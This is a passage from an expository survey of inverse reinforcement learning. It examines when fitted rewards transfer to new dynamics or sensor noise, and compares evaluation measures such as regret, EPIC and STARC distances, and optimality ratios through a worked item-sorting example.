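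A reward can also fail in a new setting if the person fitting it assumes the wrong dynamics or discount factor for the source setting. By contrast, misjudging how randomly a Boltzmann-rational expert acts only multiplies the fitted reward by a positive number, which leaves its ranking of policies unchanged.

### Watching experts in more than one environment

Demonstrations from a second environment can reveal that a reward is wrong even though it fit the data from the first. If the floor had different odds of slipping, the two grid rewards would no longer have the same average, and an expert's behaviour would show which one was wrong.

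Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study when two environments are enough to recover a reward that transfers. Their rewards depend only on the state and action, but shaping still causes the redistribution problem. Suppose a turn leads to the ring road half the time, and the ring road has a potential of 10. Ignoring discounting, shaping adds 5 to the reward for the turn and later takes back 10 half the time. If ice reduces the chance of reaching the ring road to one in ten, the turn still gets the extra 5, but shaping later takes back only 1 on average.

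In each environment, some changes to the reward can't be detected from the expert's behavior, and data from two environments leaves only the changes that are undetectable in both. Earlier researchers had shown that if the only such change is adding a constant to every reward, two experts with the same goals are enough to determine the reward up to that constant. But that result assumed perfect knowledge of the experts' policies. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example in which a tiny error in that knowledge can lead to the wrong reward. The true reward is 1 in one state and 0 in another. In the first environment, actions have no effect on the next state, and in the second, one action in one state has a very slight effect. The earlier condition holds, yet both experts look optimal or nearly so for the negative of the true reward, because neither has much control over which state it ends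 up in. In a third environment, where the agent can choose to leave the good state, the negated reward gives it an incentive to leave.

Their remedy is to measure how different the two sets are instead of only checking whether they overlap. The sets are flat spaces, like lines or planes, so the measure is an angle θ between them. (It is technically the second *principal angle*, since the first is always zero.) If both experts are within a small amount δ of optimal for the fitted reward, then the regret from using it under any dynamics at all is at most

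δ / (k · sin²(θ/2)),

where k depends on the decision problem and on how strongly the experts favour varied choices. At θ = 90° the squared sine is 0.5, and at 10° it is about 0.0076, so the guarantee is about 66 times weaker. A pair of environments that barely differ is therefore a poor source of evidence even if it passes the older test.

A second theorem covers a single expert. It guarantees limited regret when the new dynamics are close enough to the source's, and the bound grows as the two diverge. This is compatible with the finding that even a tiny change in dynamics can leave two perfect fits at the maximum distance, because Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour limit how large the rewards can be, while Skalse and Abate's distance doesn't depend on their size. In the park example, the shaping of 100 was large enough for a slight change in discounting to create a false gain of 10. With a shaping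 of 5, the false gain would be 0.5, and the driver would still take the direct route.

Both theorems apply only when experts choose every action at least occasionally and every policy reaches every state with some minimum probability. The constant k can also be extremely small, especially when experts rarely deviate from their best action, so the bound on regret may be too large to be useful. The angle still predicted the trend in transfer when Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour ran tests on a grid with wind. They fitted rewards to one expert in a north wind and one in an east wind, and the rewards transferred better to a south wind when stronger winds made the first two environments more different.

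### Choosing where to watch

Someone who can choose the environments can look for the ones that reveal most about the reward. Villin and colleagues, whose comparison of cloned policies and learned rewards was described earlier, designed a method for this. It first cycles through the available dynamics to estimate the reward roughly. It then repeatedly picks the dynamics that would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain, requests a demonstration there, and refits the reward.

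After the warm-up, the worst regret across the available dynamics provably shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations. Having more dynamics to choose from lengthens the warm-up but does not slow this rate. For dynamics outside the available set, the regret bound has an extra term for parts of the reward that matter there but cannot be learned from any of the available dynamics. More demonstrations cannot reduce that term. The proofs assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert hesitates to a known degree.

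The advantage of actively choosing training environments depends on how they differ in what they reveal about the reward. When all ten environments revealed the same things, the choice made no difference. When they differed evenly, the method picked them about equally often, much as simple cycling would. It did best when they differed unevenly. In a test with 100 random mazes, choosing actively from the start gave as low a regret after 20 demonstrations as cycling did after 100. That version skipped the warm-up that the proofs require, and the version with a warm-up needed about 60 demonstrations to catch up.

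The active method often chose mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any goal. These demonstrations were still informative, because the expert's random wandering showed that it valued all the squares it could reach equally.

### Choosing a reward when no more data will come

Sometimes people must choose a policy even though they can't narrow the feasible set. They usually use whichever reward in the set the fitting method happens to return. Lazzati and Metelli instead propose choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case regret across all rewards in the set.

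For the sorter at ε = 0.3, with c anywhere from 1/9 to 9, the policy with the smallest worst-case regret is to take a third of the items the sensor reads as "good" and leave everything else. It loses at most 1/3 per item. Leaving everything could lose 0.44, following the sensor could lose 1, and taking everything could lose 4. Lazzati and Metelli call the smallest achievable worst-case loss the *uninformativeness* of the data for the task. It is 1/3 at ε = 0.3 and zero at ε = 0.1, where the same policy is best for every c in the range. It measures, before anyone runs a test, how much loss the gaps in the data could cause.

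Planning for the worst case can be too cautious, and the calculation is often hard. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) minimise the average regret instead. This is the same as planning with the average reward, or *centroid*, because a policy's return under the average reward is the average of its returns under each reward.

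The result depends on how the average is weighted. If every c between 1/9 and 9 counts equally, the average is about 4.56, and at ε = 0.3 the agent leaves everything, which is right for an expert with c = 3. If the weight is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that the range from 1/9 to 1 counts as much as the range from 1 to 9, the average is about 2.02. The agent then follows the sensor and loses 0.1 per item.

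Lazzati and Metelli show that weighting all rewards of limited size equally can favour some expert policies over others. They construct weights that favour none of the relevant policies, and the resulting centroids are very simple. For an expert who always acts optimally, the centroid assigns 1 to the expert's action in each state the expert visited and 0 to any other action there. For a maximum causal entropy expert, it assigns each action the logarithm of the probability that the expert chose it.

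These rewards favour repeating what the expert did. In simulations on a grid where the direction keys had been reversed, agents using them tended to replay the expert's keypresses. If we treat the sensor's reading as the state in the sorting example, the centroid gives a reward of 1 for taking an item after a "good" reading or leaving it after a "bad" one. An agent that optimises this reward will follow the sensor at every noise level, as a copy of the expert's policy would. The centroid is a reasonable default when nothing else is known, but it doesn't include the fact that a bad item carries a penalty of 3.

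### Errors in the estimate

Even if only one reward is possible in principle, people have to estimate it from limited data. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) focus on this estimation problem in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. To single out one reward, they fix by convention the average reward in each state under a chosen reference policy. The sorting example similarly sets the value of leaving an item to 0.

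The obvious method is to estimate the reward at the source, freeze it, and plan with it at the target. Hao and colleagues compare this with a *coupled* method that solves the source and target equations together, so that the target affects how the source data are used. With unlimited data, the two methods give the same answer. With limited data, the first method passes leftover error in the source equations directly into the target values, so doubling that error roughly doubles its effect. The coupled method cancels this direct effect, but both methods still have other errors, including those from having too few observations of the target's dynamics. Results from a sepsis treatment simulator agreed with the theory. Both methods use the same convention, so neither helps if that convention is wrong.

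A fitted reward may also have a low average error on its data and still lead to bad behaviour. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove that a low enough average error guarantees low regret if every combination of state and action has some chance of appearing in the data. But they also prove that, for any fixed level of error above zero, there are data distributions where a learned reward can be that accurate on average and a policy that is optimal under it can still have high regret. This happens when a bad policy relies on situations that are rare in the data. Large errors in the reward for those situations barely raise its average error, and optimisation then steers the agent towards them. The problem can persist even when developers penalise the agent for straying from a reference policy, as they commonly do with language models.

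The sorting example shows this without any change in the sensor. At ε = 0.1, the expert takes a bad item in 5% of cases. Suppose someone rates every outcome in the expert's log, and a model learns every rating correctly except c, which it puts at 0.1 instead of 3. Its average error is 5% of 2.9, or 0.145. An agent that optimises this reward takes everything, because 0.1 is below the lower limit of 1/9, and its regret is 1.3 per item. An average error below about 0.144 would have ruled out this failure.

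If the expert had a better sensor, with ε = 0.01, only 0.5% of the log would be bad items that the expert took. A model that set c to 0.01 would then have an average error of about 0.015, roughly a tenth of the earlier error, but an agent optimising it would still take everything, with a regret of 1.48. Average error is therefore a weaker test of whether a model has learned how bad mistakes are when the expert is more skilled.

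The error also has to be lower for the reward to work in a new setting. For the model trained on the log at ε = 0.1, an average error below 0.144 is enough for the agent to behave well at ε = 0.1, but the error must be below about 0.033 for the agent to also behave well at ε = 0.3.

### When only the sensor changes

The transfer theorems above concern changes in the world's dynamics or in discounting. A worse sensor changes neither, so we can only infer what the theorems imply for noise.

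Suppose a fitted reward differs from the true one only by potential shaping and redistribution, both defined on the real states of the world. It will then rank policies correctly at every noise level, including policies that act on noisy readings. Shaping adds the same −Φ(s₀) to every run, whatever the agent sees. Redistribution leaves the average reward for each state and action unchanged, because the odds of each outcome stay the same.

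A reward that fits the data perfectly can fail in a new setting if it depends on the noise level in the original data. When an agent can't see the state, its beliefs serve as its states, so a worse sensor acts like a change in dynamics. For example, a "good" reading raises the sorter's belief to 0.9 at ε = 0.1 but only to 0.7 at ε = 0.3. Suppose someone attaches the reward to the reading and records that taking an item after "good" is worth 0.6, the correct average at ε = 0.1. At ε = 0.3, the true average is −0.2, but the fitted reward is still 0.6. This is the same mistake as treating the payments (0, 2) and (1, 1) as equivalent after the odds have changed. Attaching the reward to the item's actual quality avoids this mistake.

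Most of the theorems don't carry over directly to beliefs:

- Skalse and Abate's impossibility results let the reward vary freely with each state and transition. A reward based on the item's quality has much less freedom, since taking an item at belief b must be worth b − (1 − b)c. The result that perfect fits can be at the maximum distance therefore doesn't follow.
- Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's guarantees need a finite set of states, all of which every policy sometimes reaches. With repeated readings there can be infinitely many beliefs, and a sorter with ε = 0.1 never has a belief of 0.7.
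- Hao and colleagues need source data that cover the situations the agent will meet at the target, which fails for the same reason.

Villin and colleagues' guarantee comes closest, because it allows for states that some environments never reach. With one reading per item, there are only a few possible beliefs, and the value of taking an item is a weighted sum of b and 1 − b. The guarantee would still require knowing the sensor at each noise level and how much the expert hesitates. The sorter in the example never hesitates, so its choices at ε = 0.1 show only that c is between 1/9 and 9. Only observations under other conditions, such as other noise levels, can narrow that range.

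## What should be measured when a fitted reward is moved to new data?

A fitted reward can support the claim that it predicts what the expert will do under new conditions, or the claim that an agent optimising it will get good results, judged by the true reward. Which claim matters depends on the purpose. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, inferred preferences that differ from the expert's own are acceptable when the goal is only to imitate the expert, as long as they help, but not when the goal is to understand the expert.

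A reward can pass one test and fail the other. For the pessimistic sorter described earlier, whose true c was 1, a fit of c = 3 predicted every choice but made an agent give up 0.2 per item at ε = 0.3. Checking predictions requires only watching the expert under the new conditions, but judging results requires the true reward, which testers usually know only in simulations.

### Predicting the expert's choices

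To test prediction, the tester freezes the fitted reward, finds the best policy for it at the new noise level, and compares that policy's choices with the expert's. *Action agreement* is the share of choices that match, counted over the situations the expert meets at that noise level. It is easy to interpret but ignores confidence. A mismatch counts the same whether the model gave the expert's action a 49% chance or a 1% chance.

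The *held-out log-likelihood* takes confidence into account. For n choices that played no part in the fit, it is

(1/n) · Σ ln P(aᵢ | oᵢ),

where P(aᵢ | oᵢ) is the probability that the frozen model gave to the expert's action aᵢ after the observation oᵢ. Perfect prediction scores 0, and guessing between two actions with a coin scores −0.69. A single action that the model thought impossible makes the score minus infinity, so the model has to allow for some hesitation, as the Bradley–Terry formula does. The amount of hesitation must stay frozen too, because refitting it at the target could hide a bad reward.

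Suppose a sorter with c = 3 hesitates according to that formula and works at ε = 0.3. The average score is −0.55 for a model with c = 3, −0.65 for c = 1 and −0.84 for c = 8. The model with c = 8 predicts worse than a coin flip because it gives the sorter a 15% chance of taking an item after a "good" reading, when the real chance is 45%. Yet an agent that optimises c = 8 at this noise level correctly leaves every item.

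The score for the true c also falls as noise increases, from −0.45 at ε = 0.1 to −0.55 at ε = 0.3, because the sorter's choices become harder to predict. A drop in log-likelihood between noise levels therefore does not by itself show that a reward has failed. It is more useful to compare the reward with other models at the same noise level.

### Fitting on one design and testing on another

One way to hold out data is cross-validation, which splits one dataset, fits the model on one part and tests it on the other. Busemeyer and Wang (2000), in *Model Comparisons and Model Selections Based on Generalization Criterion Methodology*, explain that this is a weak test when there is plenty of data, because both parts come from the same experimental design. In large samples the parts look almost identical, so a model that fits one will fit the other. For example, if we split a million of the expert's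 choices at ε = 0.1 in half, the values c = 0.2, 1 and 8 all predict the second half perfectly.

Their *generalization criterion*, which formalises a suggestion that Mosier made in 1951, uses a new design for the test. The tester estimates each model's parameters on the first design, uses the same values to predict results on the second, and then compares the errors:

g = D(model a) − D(model b)

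D is any measure of prediction error on the second design, such as the share of wrong predictions or the negative log-likelihood. If g is positive, model b predicts better on the second design. In the sorting example, let model a be a copy of the expert's policy at ε = 0.1 and model b be the reward with c = 3. At ε = 0.3, model a gets half the expert's choices wrong and model b gets none wrong, so g is 0.5.

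Busemeyer and Wang add two checks before the comparison. First, the new design must make the models' predictions differ. At ε = 0.2, c = 1 and c = 3 predict the same choices, so no amount of data there could separate them, but their predictions differ at ε = 0.3. Second, the original design must allow the parameters to be estimated precisely. The sorter's choices at ε = 0.1 fail this check because they fit any c from 1/9 to 9. A wrong prediction at ε = 0.3 could then come from picking the wrong c in that range, even if the expert's c is fixed.

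Researchers can also refit the model in each setting and see whether the parameters match. Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022), in *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, did this with 291 people aged 8 to 30, who each completed three learning tasks. The average learning rate for good outcomes, meaning how strongly a good outcome changes a person's expectations, was 0.07 in one task, 0.22 in another and 0.77 in the third. The randomness of people's choices carried over better, since a person's value in one task helped to predict their value in another, though less well than if the parameter had carried over fully. The study didn't test whether fitted rewards transfer, because these parameters describe how people learn and choose rather than what they want, but it does show that a model can fit the same people well in several settings with very different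 parameter values in each.

### Judging the results by the true reward

To test results, the tester re-optimises the fitted reward under the target conditions and scores the resulting policy by the true reward. Let π* be the best target policy for the true reward, π̂ the best target policy for the fitted reward, and J a policy's true return at the target. Then

regret = J(π*) − J(π̂).

*Inverse learning error*, which Shahryari and Doshi take from Choi and Kim, keeps the starting states separate. If V(π) lists the true return of policy π from every starting state, then

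inverse learning error = ‖V(π*) − V(π̂)‖,

where the bars stand for the length of the list of differences. The two measures can give different numbers for the same mistake. At ε = 0.3, an agent with c = 1 loses 0.2 after each "good" reading and nothing after each "bad" one. Its regret is the average, 0.1, but if we treat the reading as the starting state, its inverse learning error is 0.2. Shahryari and Doshi calculated the error in the patroller's own environment, where it measures the damage from noisy recordings. To measure transfer, the values have to come from the target.

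The *normalised value difference* expresses the loss as a fraction of the best return and averages it over N target environments:

(1/N) · Σ (Jₙ(π*ₙ) − Jₙ(π̂ₙ)) / Jₙ(π*ₙ)

Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, used this measure to test rewards learned from experts who shared a goal but discounted the future differently. For each task, they generated 100 random environments, each with new dynamics and a new discount factor. In the simplest task, the agent chooses between a likely reward and larger but riskier ones. One method lost an average of 0.9% of the best return, with a standard deviation of 4.0%, and another lost 21%, with a standard deviation of 25%. Losses in this task can't be negative, so the first method must have lost almost nothing in most environments and much more in a few, which the average alone would not show.

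They also studied this task with only two experts and unknown discount factors. Every pair of discount factors they tried allowed a reward that reproduced both experts' policies exactly, but about 40% of these rewards had an error above 0.5 in the new environments.

The normalised value difference works only when the best return is above zero. For the sorter at ε = 0.3, the best return is exactly 0, so the ratio is undefined. If the best return were negative, a loss would show up as a gain. Plain regret avoids both problems.

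### Error need not grow with noise

The table compares two fits that are both perfect at ε = 0.1. The expert has c = 3, and each agent knows the correct noise level. Agreement is with the re-solved expert, meaning the best policy for c = 3 at that noise level. (Comparing with the frozen expert, which keeps its old policy, would give different figures.)

| ε | Re-solved expert | c = 1: agreement | c = 1: regret | c = 8: agreement | c = 8: regret |
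|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | follows the sensor | 100% | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 0.2 | follows the sensor | 100% | 0 | 50% | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | leaves everything | 50% | 0.1 | 100% | 0 |
| 0.4 | leaves everything | 50% | 0.3 | 100% | 0 |

With c = 1, the error grows with the noise, but with c = 8 it appears at ε = 0.2 and then disappears. This happens because a sorter with c of 1 or more stops following the sensor when ε passes 1/(1 + c), which is 0.11 for c = 8, 0.25 for c = 3 and 0.5 for c = 1. The fit with c = 8 stops following the sensor too early, so it is wrong only between 0.11 and 0.25. Within that range, its regret falls from 0.28 to zero as the noise grows, because the sensor it ignores becomes less useful. Testing only at ε = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4 would miss the error.

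The table also shows why agreement can't replace regret as a measure. With c = 1, agreement is 50% at both ε = 0.3 and ε = 0.4, but regret triples because the same wrong choice loses more reward at ε = 0.4.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

A third option is to compare the fitted reward with the true one directly, without computing a policy. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of what testing a single policy can miss. A user prefers A to B and B to C, but the fitted reward ranks A first, C second and B third. The agent behaves perfectly as long as it can reach A, but if A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's least favourite.

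The simplest distance is the difference between the fitted and true values, but it is misleading. A fit of c = 1 is 2 away from the true value and a fit of c = 8 is 5 away, yet c = 8 does better at ε = 0.3 and 0.4. Multiplying every reward by 10 also makes the difference large without changing any decision. Conversely, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that two rewards that rank all policies in reverse order can be arbitrarily close if all their values are tiny.

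Gleave and colleagues' *EPIC* distance first removes potential shaping, the kind of change described earlier that pays for entering a state and charges for leaving it. It replaces each reward R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where E is an average over states S and S′ and actions A that the tester draws at random. Any potential attached to s or s′ appears both in the original reward and in the averages, and cancels. The next step is to calculate the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of transitions. The distance is

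√((1 − ρ)/2),

which is 0 for rewards that differ only in scale and shaping and 1 for exact opposites.

EPIC doesn't use the target's dynamics, so one EPIC distance can be used for many targets. It gives an upper bound on regret, but the bound is useful only if the sample covers the transitions that the optimised policies will make. Gleave and colleagues showed what happens otherwise by building a reward for a simulated maze that was correct everywhere except near one spot, where it was higher than at the real goal. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.00005 on transitions from an expert and 0.017 on transitions from random exploration, since neither went near the spot often. On a mixture of the two, the distance was 0.397. Policies trained on this reward had an average return of about −30, compared with about −5 for policies trained on the true reward.

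Broad coverage also has a drawback. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that EPIC's averages include transitions far from the learned reward's training data, where the reward's values may be inaccurate. The paper proposes an alternative distance, DARD, which averages over transitions drawn from the environment's dynamics.

*STARC* distances, the family to which Skalse and Abate's distance in the previous section belongs, go further and also remove redistribution between next states. One version replaces the reward for each state and action with

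E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where S′ follows the dynamics and V is the return of some fixed policy, such as choosing at random. The tester then scales both results to the same size and measures how far apart they are. For a test in a new environment, Skalse and colleagues recommend using that environment's dynamics. The distance gives both an upper and a lower limit on worst-case regret.

They compared the distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC. In a simulated robot arm, they had to estimate the STARC distance from samples. The estimate was about 0.9 for two equivalent rewards, whose real distance was 0, and 1.7 for exact opposites. They suggest that sampling errors add up instead of cancelling, so such estimates may be good for ranking rewards but not for deciding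 whether one is close enough to use.

For the sorter, the STARC distance from the true reward (halved so that its maximum is 1) is 0.23 for c = 1 and 0.10 for c = 8, which reverses the order of the raw differences. The formula doesn't include the sensor, so these distances are the same at every noise level, but at ε = 0.2 the closer reward does worse. The upper limit on regret still holds with a noisy sensor, because acting on noisy readings is equivalent to seeing the state and sometimes acting at random. The lower limit may not hold, because the policies that the fitted reward ranks wrongly may require an agent that sees the state without noise.

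Computing these distances also requires the true reward. When querying it takes a lot of resources, Gleave and colleagues suggest building a good stand-in once and comparing every fitted reward with it. A fitted reward's distance from the true reward is then at most its distance from the stand-in plus the stand-in's distance from the true reward.

### Which policies to compare

A return of −0.1 means little unless we know what returns other policies would have had. Here is how the fit with c = 1 compares with four others at ε = 0.3.

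| Policy at ε = 0.3 | Agreement | Return | Explanation the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted c = 1, re-optimised | 50% | −0.1 | |
| True reward, re-optimised | 100% | 0 | The new conditions are so hard that nothing does well |
| Direct copy of the source policy | 50% | −0.1 | Copying would have worked just as well |
| Random choice | 50% | −0.5 | The task is so easy that anything does well |
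| Reward refitted at ε = 0.3, re-optimised | 100% | 0 | No reward of this form can describe the expert here |

Under the true reward, the best possible return has fallen to 0, so the reward with c = 1 accounts for a loss of only 0.1, not the whole drop from 0.3. The copied policy does equally well, so learning this reward has brought no benefit at this noise level. Random choice has a far worse return but also agrees with the expert half the time, which makes 50% agreement much less impressive.

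Refitting the reward to target data distinguishes a failure of transfer from a failure of the model. Here the refitted reward succeeds, because an expert who leaves everything at ε = 0.3 must have c above 2.33, and any such value leads to the right policy. If it had failed too, the more likely causes would be the reward's features, the assumptions about how the expert chooses, or the description of the sensor. The refitted reward should be tested on target data that it wasn't fitted to, since otherwise it has an unfair advantage.

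All of this assumes that re-optimisation works, but in large problems the training algorithm may fail to find a good policy even for a good reward. Running the same algorithm on the true reward helps to reveal such failures, though that comparison also has some error. In a version of Gleave and colleagues' maze with the wall moved, policies trained on the true reward had an average return of −6.59, while those trained on a reward learned from preferences had −5.04. No policy can beat the best one for the true reward, so the policies trained on the true reward must have fallen short of the best by at least 1.5. Smaller differences between learned rewards in that maze are therefore hard to interpret.

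A quick extra check is to score each trained policy by the fitted reward as well. If some other policy, such as the copied one, scores higher, the optimiser has failed. This check can also reveal when such a failure makes a bad reward look good. The best policy for c = 1 at ε = 0.3 follows the sensor and scores 0.2 by the fitted reward. If the algorithm got stuck on leaving everything, it would score 0 by the fitted reward but have no regret by the true one, so the regret measurement would not reveal that the fitted reward was bad.

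### Quality and stability

Testers often report how much performance drops between source and target, but the drop can be small because performance was already low on the source. For example, leaving every item earns 0 at all four noise levels, so its performance never drops, but at ε = 0.1 it earns 0.3 less than following the sensor would.

Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, deal with this by giving each model two scores. Their models predict the paths of road users and don't learn rewards, but the scoring method would work for a frozen reward's prediction errors too. Both scores start from a ratio,

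(error of the reference) / (error of the model),

so a value above 1 means that the model beats the reference. For *quality*, the reference is a naive model that ignores the map and other road users. For *stability*, it is the same model's own error in an experiment with no deliberate shift. Navarro and colleagues calculate the ratio on familiar and on shifted scenes, multiply the two and take the square root, then average the results over five measures of error and three kinds of shift.

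The two rankings were nearly the reverse of each other. When the published scores are averaged over the three shifts, the Wayformer model had the highest quality, at 2.80, and a stability of 0.95. The naive model had the highest stability, at 1.03, and a quality of 1 by definition. Navarro and colleagues trained each model only once per benchmark, so small differences in either score could be due to chance. They also note that the choice of naive model is hard to justify on principle, and a different one would change the quality scores.

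The stability score also mixes the difficulty of the shifted scenes with the error caused by not having trained on them, because the reference error comes from different scenes. On the benchmark with unfamiliar road layouts, the naive model's stability was 1.19. Even on familiar scenes, its predicted paths were closer to the real ones than in the unshifted experiment, probably because movement in those scenes was easier to predict, although it did slightly worse on the two measures that count misses and collisions. Testing a model trained on all kinds of scenes on the same shifted scenes would separate the two effects, just as a refitted reward does for the sorter.

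## What does a score on the expert's own policy mean?

Testers can't measure regret without knowing the true reward, but they usually have records of the expert's behaviour, so many papers report how well a fitted reward accounts for those records. Researchers who generate many candidate rewards and keep the best often call this score a candidate's *fitness*. Papers define fitness differently, so the same reward can have high fitness under one paper's definition and low fitness under another's.

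### Separating the expert from other behaviour

Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, have a large language model write candidate rewards as short Python programs. They collect states from expert demonstrations and "negative" states, mostly from an agent acting at random. A candidate reward r has a high fitness if it gives high values to expert states and low values to negative ones:

f(r) = E_expert[ln D(s)] + E_negative[ln(1 − D(s))], with D(s) = e^(r(s)) / (e^(r(s)) + π(a | s)).

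E is an average over the states in each set, and π(a | s) is the probability that the current policy gives to the action. D(s) estimates the chance that state s came from the expert. If π is 0.25 throughout, a reward of 2 for every expert state and −4 for every negative state has a fitness of −0.10. Swapping the two rewards lowers the fitness to −6.1.

Since f adds two logarithms of probabilities, it can't be above 0. The "fitness of 1.0" that Sapora and colleagues also report is an accuracy, meaning that every expert state got a higher value than the negative states. In BabyAI, a set of simple grid-world tasks, accuracy reached 1.0 in training and on held-out trajectories for all 20 tasks, with only eight expert demonstrations per task. The held-out trajectories came from the same tasks as the training ones, so this test involved no deliberate shift. Accuracy also reached 1.0 on recordings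 of people using an Android clock app.

Perfect accuracy did not guarantee a good policy. In a task where the agent must open the door that matches a key, agents trained on the GRACE reward succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 79% for agents trained on the true reward. On several other tasks, the GRACE reward did as well as the true one or better, probably because the true reward is given only on success, so the agent has little guidance before that.

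When a reward scores well on the recorded data but fails in training, Sapora and colleagues assume it gives too little guidance along the way. They show the language model full expert trajectories with the reward at each step, and ask it to rewrite the reward so that it rises steadily along them. In a task with two doors, agents got stuck with the original reward but trained successfully with the rewritten one. But the instruction doesn't require the added rewards to cancel out, as they do in potential-based shaping, so the rewrite could also change which policy is best.

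The reward may also be wrong. Sapora and colleagues report that GRACE often proposed rewards for the two-door task that ignored the order in which the agent had to open the doors. In BabyAI they count only the last state of each demonstration as an expert state, and a last state with both doors open may not reveal the order. They suggest adding a negative example that shows the mistake, or treating everything the trained agent does as negative. The second remedy makes fitness harder to interpret, because an agent that behaves exactly like the expert will produce the same states. No reward can then separate the two sets, and the highest possible f is 2 ln 0.5, or about −1.39.

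A learned reward can closely match the true reward and still produce a poor policy. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared learned rewards with the true ones in simulated robot tasks. With a four-legged robot, the two rewards were highly correlated, but the trained agents did poorly. With a humanoid robot, the correlation was lower, yet some agents came close to the expert's performance.

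### Matching the expert's actions, or rating them

In *Neuroevolution-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Budhraja and Oates (2016) evolve neural networks that assign a value to each square of a grid. They judge each network by deriving a policy from its values and comparing that policy with the demonstrated moves. A matching move scores 1, an opposite move scores −1, and any other move scores 0. A network's fitness is the sum of these scores over the demonstrated squares.

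The search stops when a network matches every demonstrated move, and Budhraja and Oates warn that stopping then may leave the network underfitted. Their main grid had 256 squares and at most eight demonstrations of four moves each, so a network could get a perfect fitness score by matching moves on at most an eighth of the squares. They therefore separately report errors over the whole grid. In one test with 16 demonstrations, a variant that used the same kind of fitness still chose a wrong action in about 27% of squares. They also note that values of squares, unlike rewards, transfer poorly to other environments.

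Another approach is to ask how good the expert's policy is according to the fitted reward. If J_r(π) is the return of policy π under reward r, the *optimality ratio* is

J_r(expert) / max J_r(π),

where the maximum is over all policies. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, discuss this ratio but mainly use the difference, max J_r(π) − J_r(expert), which we can call the *optimality gap*. A perfect fit has a ratio of 1 and a gap of 0.

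Multiplying every reward by 10 changes the gap but not the ratio, while adding 10 to every reward changes the ratio but not the gap. Like the normalised value difference, the ratio breaks down when returns are zero or negative, so Lazzati and colleagues restrict it to non-negative rewards and set it to 0 when the best return is 0.

| Score | What a high value shows | What a low value shows |
|---|---|---|
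| Separation (GRACE) | The reward distinguishes the expert's states from the negative examples supplied | The two sets overlap, or the reward ranks them wrongly |
| Agreement (neuroevolution) | The policy derived from the candidate repeats the demonstrated actions | The policy acts differently, though the difference may matter little |
| Optimality ratio | Hardly any policy could beat the expert's under this reward | Some other policy would do much better under this reward |

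Agreement and the optimality ratio can differ widely. In the sorting example at ε = 0.1, a fit of c = 0.05 leads an agent to take everything, so the agent agrees with the expert on only half the readings. The fit's optimality ratio is still 0.94, because under this reward the expert earns 0.4475 per item and taking everything earns 0.475.

The optimality ratio can also help explain why a reward with perfect separation fails to train a good agent. If the agent earns more than the expert under the fitted reward but fails at the task, the reward is wrong. If it earns less than the expert, it has not learned the behaviour that earns the most under that reward, and reshaping the reward may help.

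### Why a perfect score is weak evidence

If the expert acts optimally and the records are accurate, the true reward has an optimality gap of 0, so a fitted reward with a large gap must be wrong. But a gap of 0 is only weak evidence that a fitted reward is correct, because so many rewards have a gap of 0.

The extreme case is the reward of zero everywhere, which has a gap of 0 because every policy is optimal for it. Setting its ratio to 0 excludes this reward but not equivalent ones, since a reward of 1 for every action also makes all policies equally good and has a ratio of 1.

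A proof in *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) includes a case where only a constant reward, such as zero, fits the expert perfectly. Suppose a driver passes 100 equally common junctions, turning left at 99 and right at one, and the reward can depend only on the direction of the turn. If one direction has a higher reward, every turn in the other direction is a mistake, so only a reward that is equal for both makes every turn optimal. A reward of 1 for left and 0 for right describes the driver far better and has a gap of only 0.01, but choosing the candidate with the smallest gap would still select the useless constant reward.

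In the sorting example, every c between 1/9 and 9 has the maximum ratio of 1 at ε = 0.1, so c = 0.2 scores the same as the true value, c = 3.

The fit with the smaller gap can produce the worse policy, even when both scores are near-perfect. A fit of c = 0.05 has a gap of 0.0275, and a fit of c = 10 has a gap of 0.05. An agent that optimises c = 0.05 takes everything and loses 1.3 per item under the true reward, while one that optimises c = 10 leaves everything and loses 0.3. This can happen because the gap measures how much better another policy would be under the fitted reward, not how much harm that policy would do under the true one.

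Rewards with equal scores can also imply different preferences. Lazzati and colleagues imagine someone who chooses a muffin over a cake or a soup. One candidate reward gives the muffin 0.99, the cake 1 and the soup 0, and another swaps the values of the cake and the soup. Both have a gap of 0.01. If the muffins run out, the first candidate predicts that the person will choose cake and the second predicts soup. The original choice is not evidence for either prediction.

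### What a low score can mean

A low score may mean that the reward is wrong, but the true reward can also score badly. Take the sorter with c = 3 and ε = 0.1, and calculate the optimality ratio for the true reward in four situations:

| What happened | Ratio for the true reward |
|---|---|
| The sorter always follows the sensor | 1 |
| The tester wrongly assumes that the sorter sees quality perfectly | 0.6 |
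| The sorter hesitates as the Bradley–Terry formula describes | 0.35 |
| The sorter does the opposite of what they intended 20% of the time | −0.07 |

Assuming perfect sight lowers the ratio because it raises the best return from 0.3 to 0.5 per item, while the sorter still earns 0.3. The sorter who hesitates earns about 0.10, and the one who slips earns −0.02.

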